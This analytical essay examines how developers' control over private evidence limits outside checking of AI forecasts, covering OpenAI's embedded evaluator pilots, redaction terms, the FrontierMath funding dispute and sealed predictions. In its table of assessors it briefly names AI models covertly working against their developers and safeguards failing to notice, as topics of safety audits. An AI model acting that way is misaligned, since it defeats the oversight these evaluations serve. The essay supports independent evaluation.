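The safeguards that protect a developer's secrets also stop readers from checking forecasts based on them. Outsiders have rerun METR's time-horizon analysis with different assumptions and argued about the results. They can't do the same with METR's judgement that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

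Readers of a forecast built on private evidence have to trust the forecaster, who needs the developer's goodwill to get access again. The developer's choice of whom to invite back can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four evaluators estimate that a company's research has sped up by factors of 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.5, an average of 2.0. If the company wants to avoid alarming regulators and invites back only the two with the lowest estimates, the average falls to 1.65. A company trying to impress investors could invite back the two with the highest estimates instead, raising the average to 2.35.

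### What OpenAI's four agreements allow

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 show how much control a developer can keep. The company signed up four organisations as embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internals). According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, each gets some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs.

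| Assessor | What it studies | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff |
| Goodfire | How to monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
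| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Outputs from the run's checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; raw reasoning traces; selected tests; many past transcripts |

METR's access would probably be the most useful for forecasting. Someone able to sample several checkpoints from a company's largest run could measure how quickly the model's skills are growing. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, but its task is to look for misbehaviour.

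Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in detail. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who come on site. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

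### Redactions and conversations with staff

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than some earlier arrangements. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication.

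Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That ban would remove the early warning that makes inside access so valuable to forecasters. The board committee will receive the complete findings.

A redaction rule can skew what readers see even if it ignores whether a finding is flattering. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, five suggesting that progress will speed up and five suggesting that it won't. Much of the evidence for a speed-up concerns new training methods, so the company removes three of those five as trade secrets and only one of the others. Readers see two pieces of evidence for a speed-up and four against. The skew could also go the other way, since details of a company's bottlenecks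 are sensitive too. An evaluator can reduce the problem by stating which way the missing evidence points, if its agreement with the company allows that.

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

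There is a reasonable case for Apollo's rule, because an employee may be wrong or repeating a rumour, and a formal attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But forecasters often want opinions that nobody can formally confirm, such as the remark about "signs of life" that Anthropic's researchers made to METR. Under the rule, METR could have published that remark only if Anthropic had vouched for it or METR had found other evidence.

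### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

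OpenAI says it is giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the list.

The disagreement grew in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he considered an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and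 not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Talks were continuing in early December, so the scope may still widen. If it doesn't, the pilot will be nearly useless for forecasting, since one part of one training run cannot show a trend across models. The episode does show the value of an evaluator's right to describe the limits on its access in public. Without Meinke's complaint, readers of Apollo's eventual reports might have assumed that it saw everything described in the November announcement. Chen's reply suggests that using this right can also strain the relationship.

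### The evaluators' own conditions

Two months before the agreements, evaluators set out what they wanted in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the terms of OpenAI's pilots.

| Condition in the letter | What it requires | OpenAI's pilots |
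|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control; no ownership by AI companies, other significant business with them, or payment that depends on findings | Transluce is unpaid and controls its text, apart from the two restrictions |
| Several viewpoints | More than one organisation, free to report disagreements with each other and with staff | Four organisations, mostly studying different questions |
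| Transparency | Public methods, findings and terms; direct contact with the board; limited redactions | Evaluators can describe their limits; Transluce can reach the board committee but cannot publish results on internal models |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Transluce's published terms mention none |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees doing similar work | Well below this, according to Transluce |

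The funding condition directly addresses the problem of the four evaluators and the selective invitations. A forecaster with guaranteed funding can keep operating after losing access to a company. But funding cannot replace the private records, so a developer could still punish an unwelcome forecast by ending access. A multi-year contract that the developer could end only for a security breach would give better protection.

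The letter also asks for several evaluators with different views. For forecasting, this would work best if two teams answered the same question. OpenAI's four assessors have mostly separate tasks, so readers will rarely learn whether a second team would have reached the same conclusion.

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example of how to codify such terms. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its OpenAI report to document the conditions it worked under. A common format would especially help readers of forecasts, who could compare the restrictions behind two conflicting estimates before deciding which to believe.

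A company could meet all five conditions and still leave outsiders unable to reproduce a forecast. The letter allows redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security and public safety, and a developer would probably argue that figures on algorithmic efficiency count as intellectual property. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers.

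### The FrontierMath dispute

An earlier dispute shows why the letter asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

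In January 2025 it emerged that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch then arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems so that it could check for unfair advantages.

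Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. The public model differed from the one OpenAI announced in December, OpenAI may have allowed much more computation per problem, and the two tests used different selections of problems, so the lower score did not show that OpenAI had cheated. Still, a forecaster who had put 25% on a trend line in December would have overestimated the performance of the model available to the public four months later.

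The 50 problems are a limited safeguard. A model with a true success rate of 25% will usually score anywhere from 13% to 37% on 50 problems by chance. Chance could therefore explain a score of 20% on that set and 28% on the rest, but a score of 5% on the set would be strong evidence that the model had benefited from seeing the solutions to the other problems.

The letter requires evaluators to disclose conflicts and asks companies to limit non-disclosure agreements, and both conditions would have helped. Disclosure from the start would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part and let readers judge the o3 result, but only a different contract could have removed OpenAI's access to the solutions.

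Goodfire may not pass the same test. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its assessments, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's reports should still disclose that OpenAI is a possible future buyer.

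METR's position is better in some ways. It has used computing credits donated by a developer, but it depends mainly on access to models, which is harder to disclose as a number and may matter more than a modest payment.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

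OpenAI said on 9 October that an internal investigation had found violations of its rules for sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust". The three safety researchers it fired replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). They also accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

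One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

Both accounts can be partly true. Someone whose job is to help outside evaluators can still share more than the rules allow, and rules can be too vague for anyone in that job to be sure of following them. The public statements don't settle which happened here. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sides with the researchers, arguing that the dismissals show the dangers of leaving AI companies to police themselves. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so this view is informed but hardly neutral.

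Whoever was right, other employees now have a reason to be careful, and the effect on forecasts could be hard to see. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about 15 interviews. If OpenAI's staff mention only what their managers have already approved, the same number of interviews there would produce less information and would tend to leave out anything surprising. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both sides better than case-by-case judgement.

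### A few trusted evaluators or figures for everyone?

Developers could make private evidence more credible in two main ways. They could give a few evaluators deep access and let them publish conclusions, or they could publish a small set of figures for everyone to analyse.

Deep access lets evaluators answer questions that no short table of figures can, such as what caused Anthropic's acceleration. But an evaluator can spend months inside a company and still produce a conclusion that readers have no good reason to believe, a problem reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

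Access provides evidence when it lets evaluators test a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends designing assessments in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The same approach suits forecasting. For example, METR could use internal data to test Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Access without a specific claim to test would have been less likely to produce a clear answer.

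Published figures also let people who disagree work from the same evidence. If OpenAI had shown its loss figures only to METR, readers might have heard about the sevenfold acceleration but not gw's argument that OpenAI was catching up after two slow years.

However, the developer chooses which figures to publish and when. It can wait until a curve looks impressive, leave out an awkward model or change the test text. Outsiders also cannot confirm that OpenAI calculated its 13 losses correctly.

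An embedded evaluator could fill this gap with little work by recalculating a few of the losses on site, checking that the list of models was complete, and confirming that the method had not changed since the last release. The public would then have figures that anyone could analyse and that someone outside the company had checked. This seems better than either remedy alone for measuring the rate of progress. Readers will still depend on a few people with deep access for explanations of that rate, because the relevant evidence includes training methods and candid interviews.

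### Scored predictions

People with access could earn trust by making dated predictions that others can score, even if they don't reveal their evidence. METR's worst-case forecast in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report was close to such a prediction, but its later warning about rogue deployments gave no date.

A modest number of predictions can expose overconfidence. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 20 independent events a 90% chance. If the evaluator is well calibrated, about 18 should happen, and the chance that 15 or fewer happen is only about 4%. If the true probability of each event is 70%, that chance rises to about 76%, so the results would probably reveal the overconfidence. Related events, such as several scores for one model, provide much less information than 20 independent ones.

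Because an informed forecast can leak secrets, some predictions would have to stay sealed for a while. Cryptography offers a simple way to do this:

1. The forecaster writes down the prediction and adds a long random string.
2. A program turns the text into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. The forecaster publishes the hash immediately.
4. After the outcome is known, the forecaster publishes the text and the string, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash.

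The random string is essential because without it a competitor could try all 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The forecaster must also announce the list of questions in advance and reveal every prediction. Otherwise, they could seal many contradictory predictions and reveal only the correct ones.

Sealed predictions build a track record but give the public no warning while they stay sealed. Evaluators could publish their less sensitive forecasts immediately and seal the rest. If the sealed forecasts proved accurate, readers would have a reason to trust the evaluators' published ones, even with the evidence redacted.

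No future event will directly show whether AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. But the rival explanation, that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning, predicts a steadier pace in 2027. METR's staff and nostalgebraist, who has seen none of the private records, could both put probabilities on the company's capability scores for the end of 2027.
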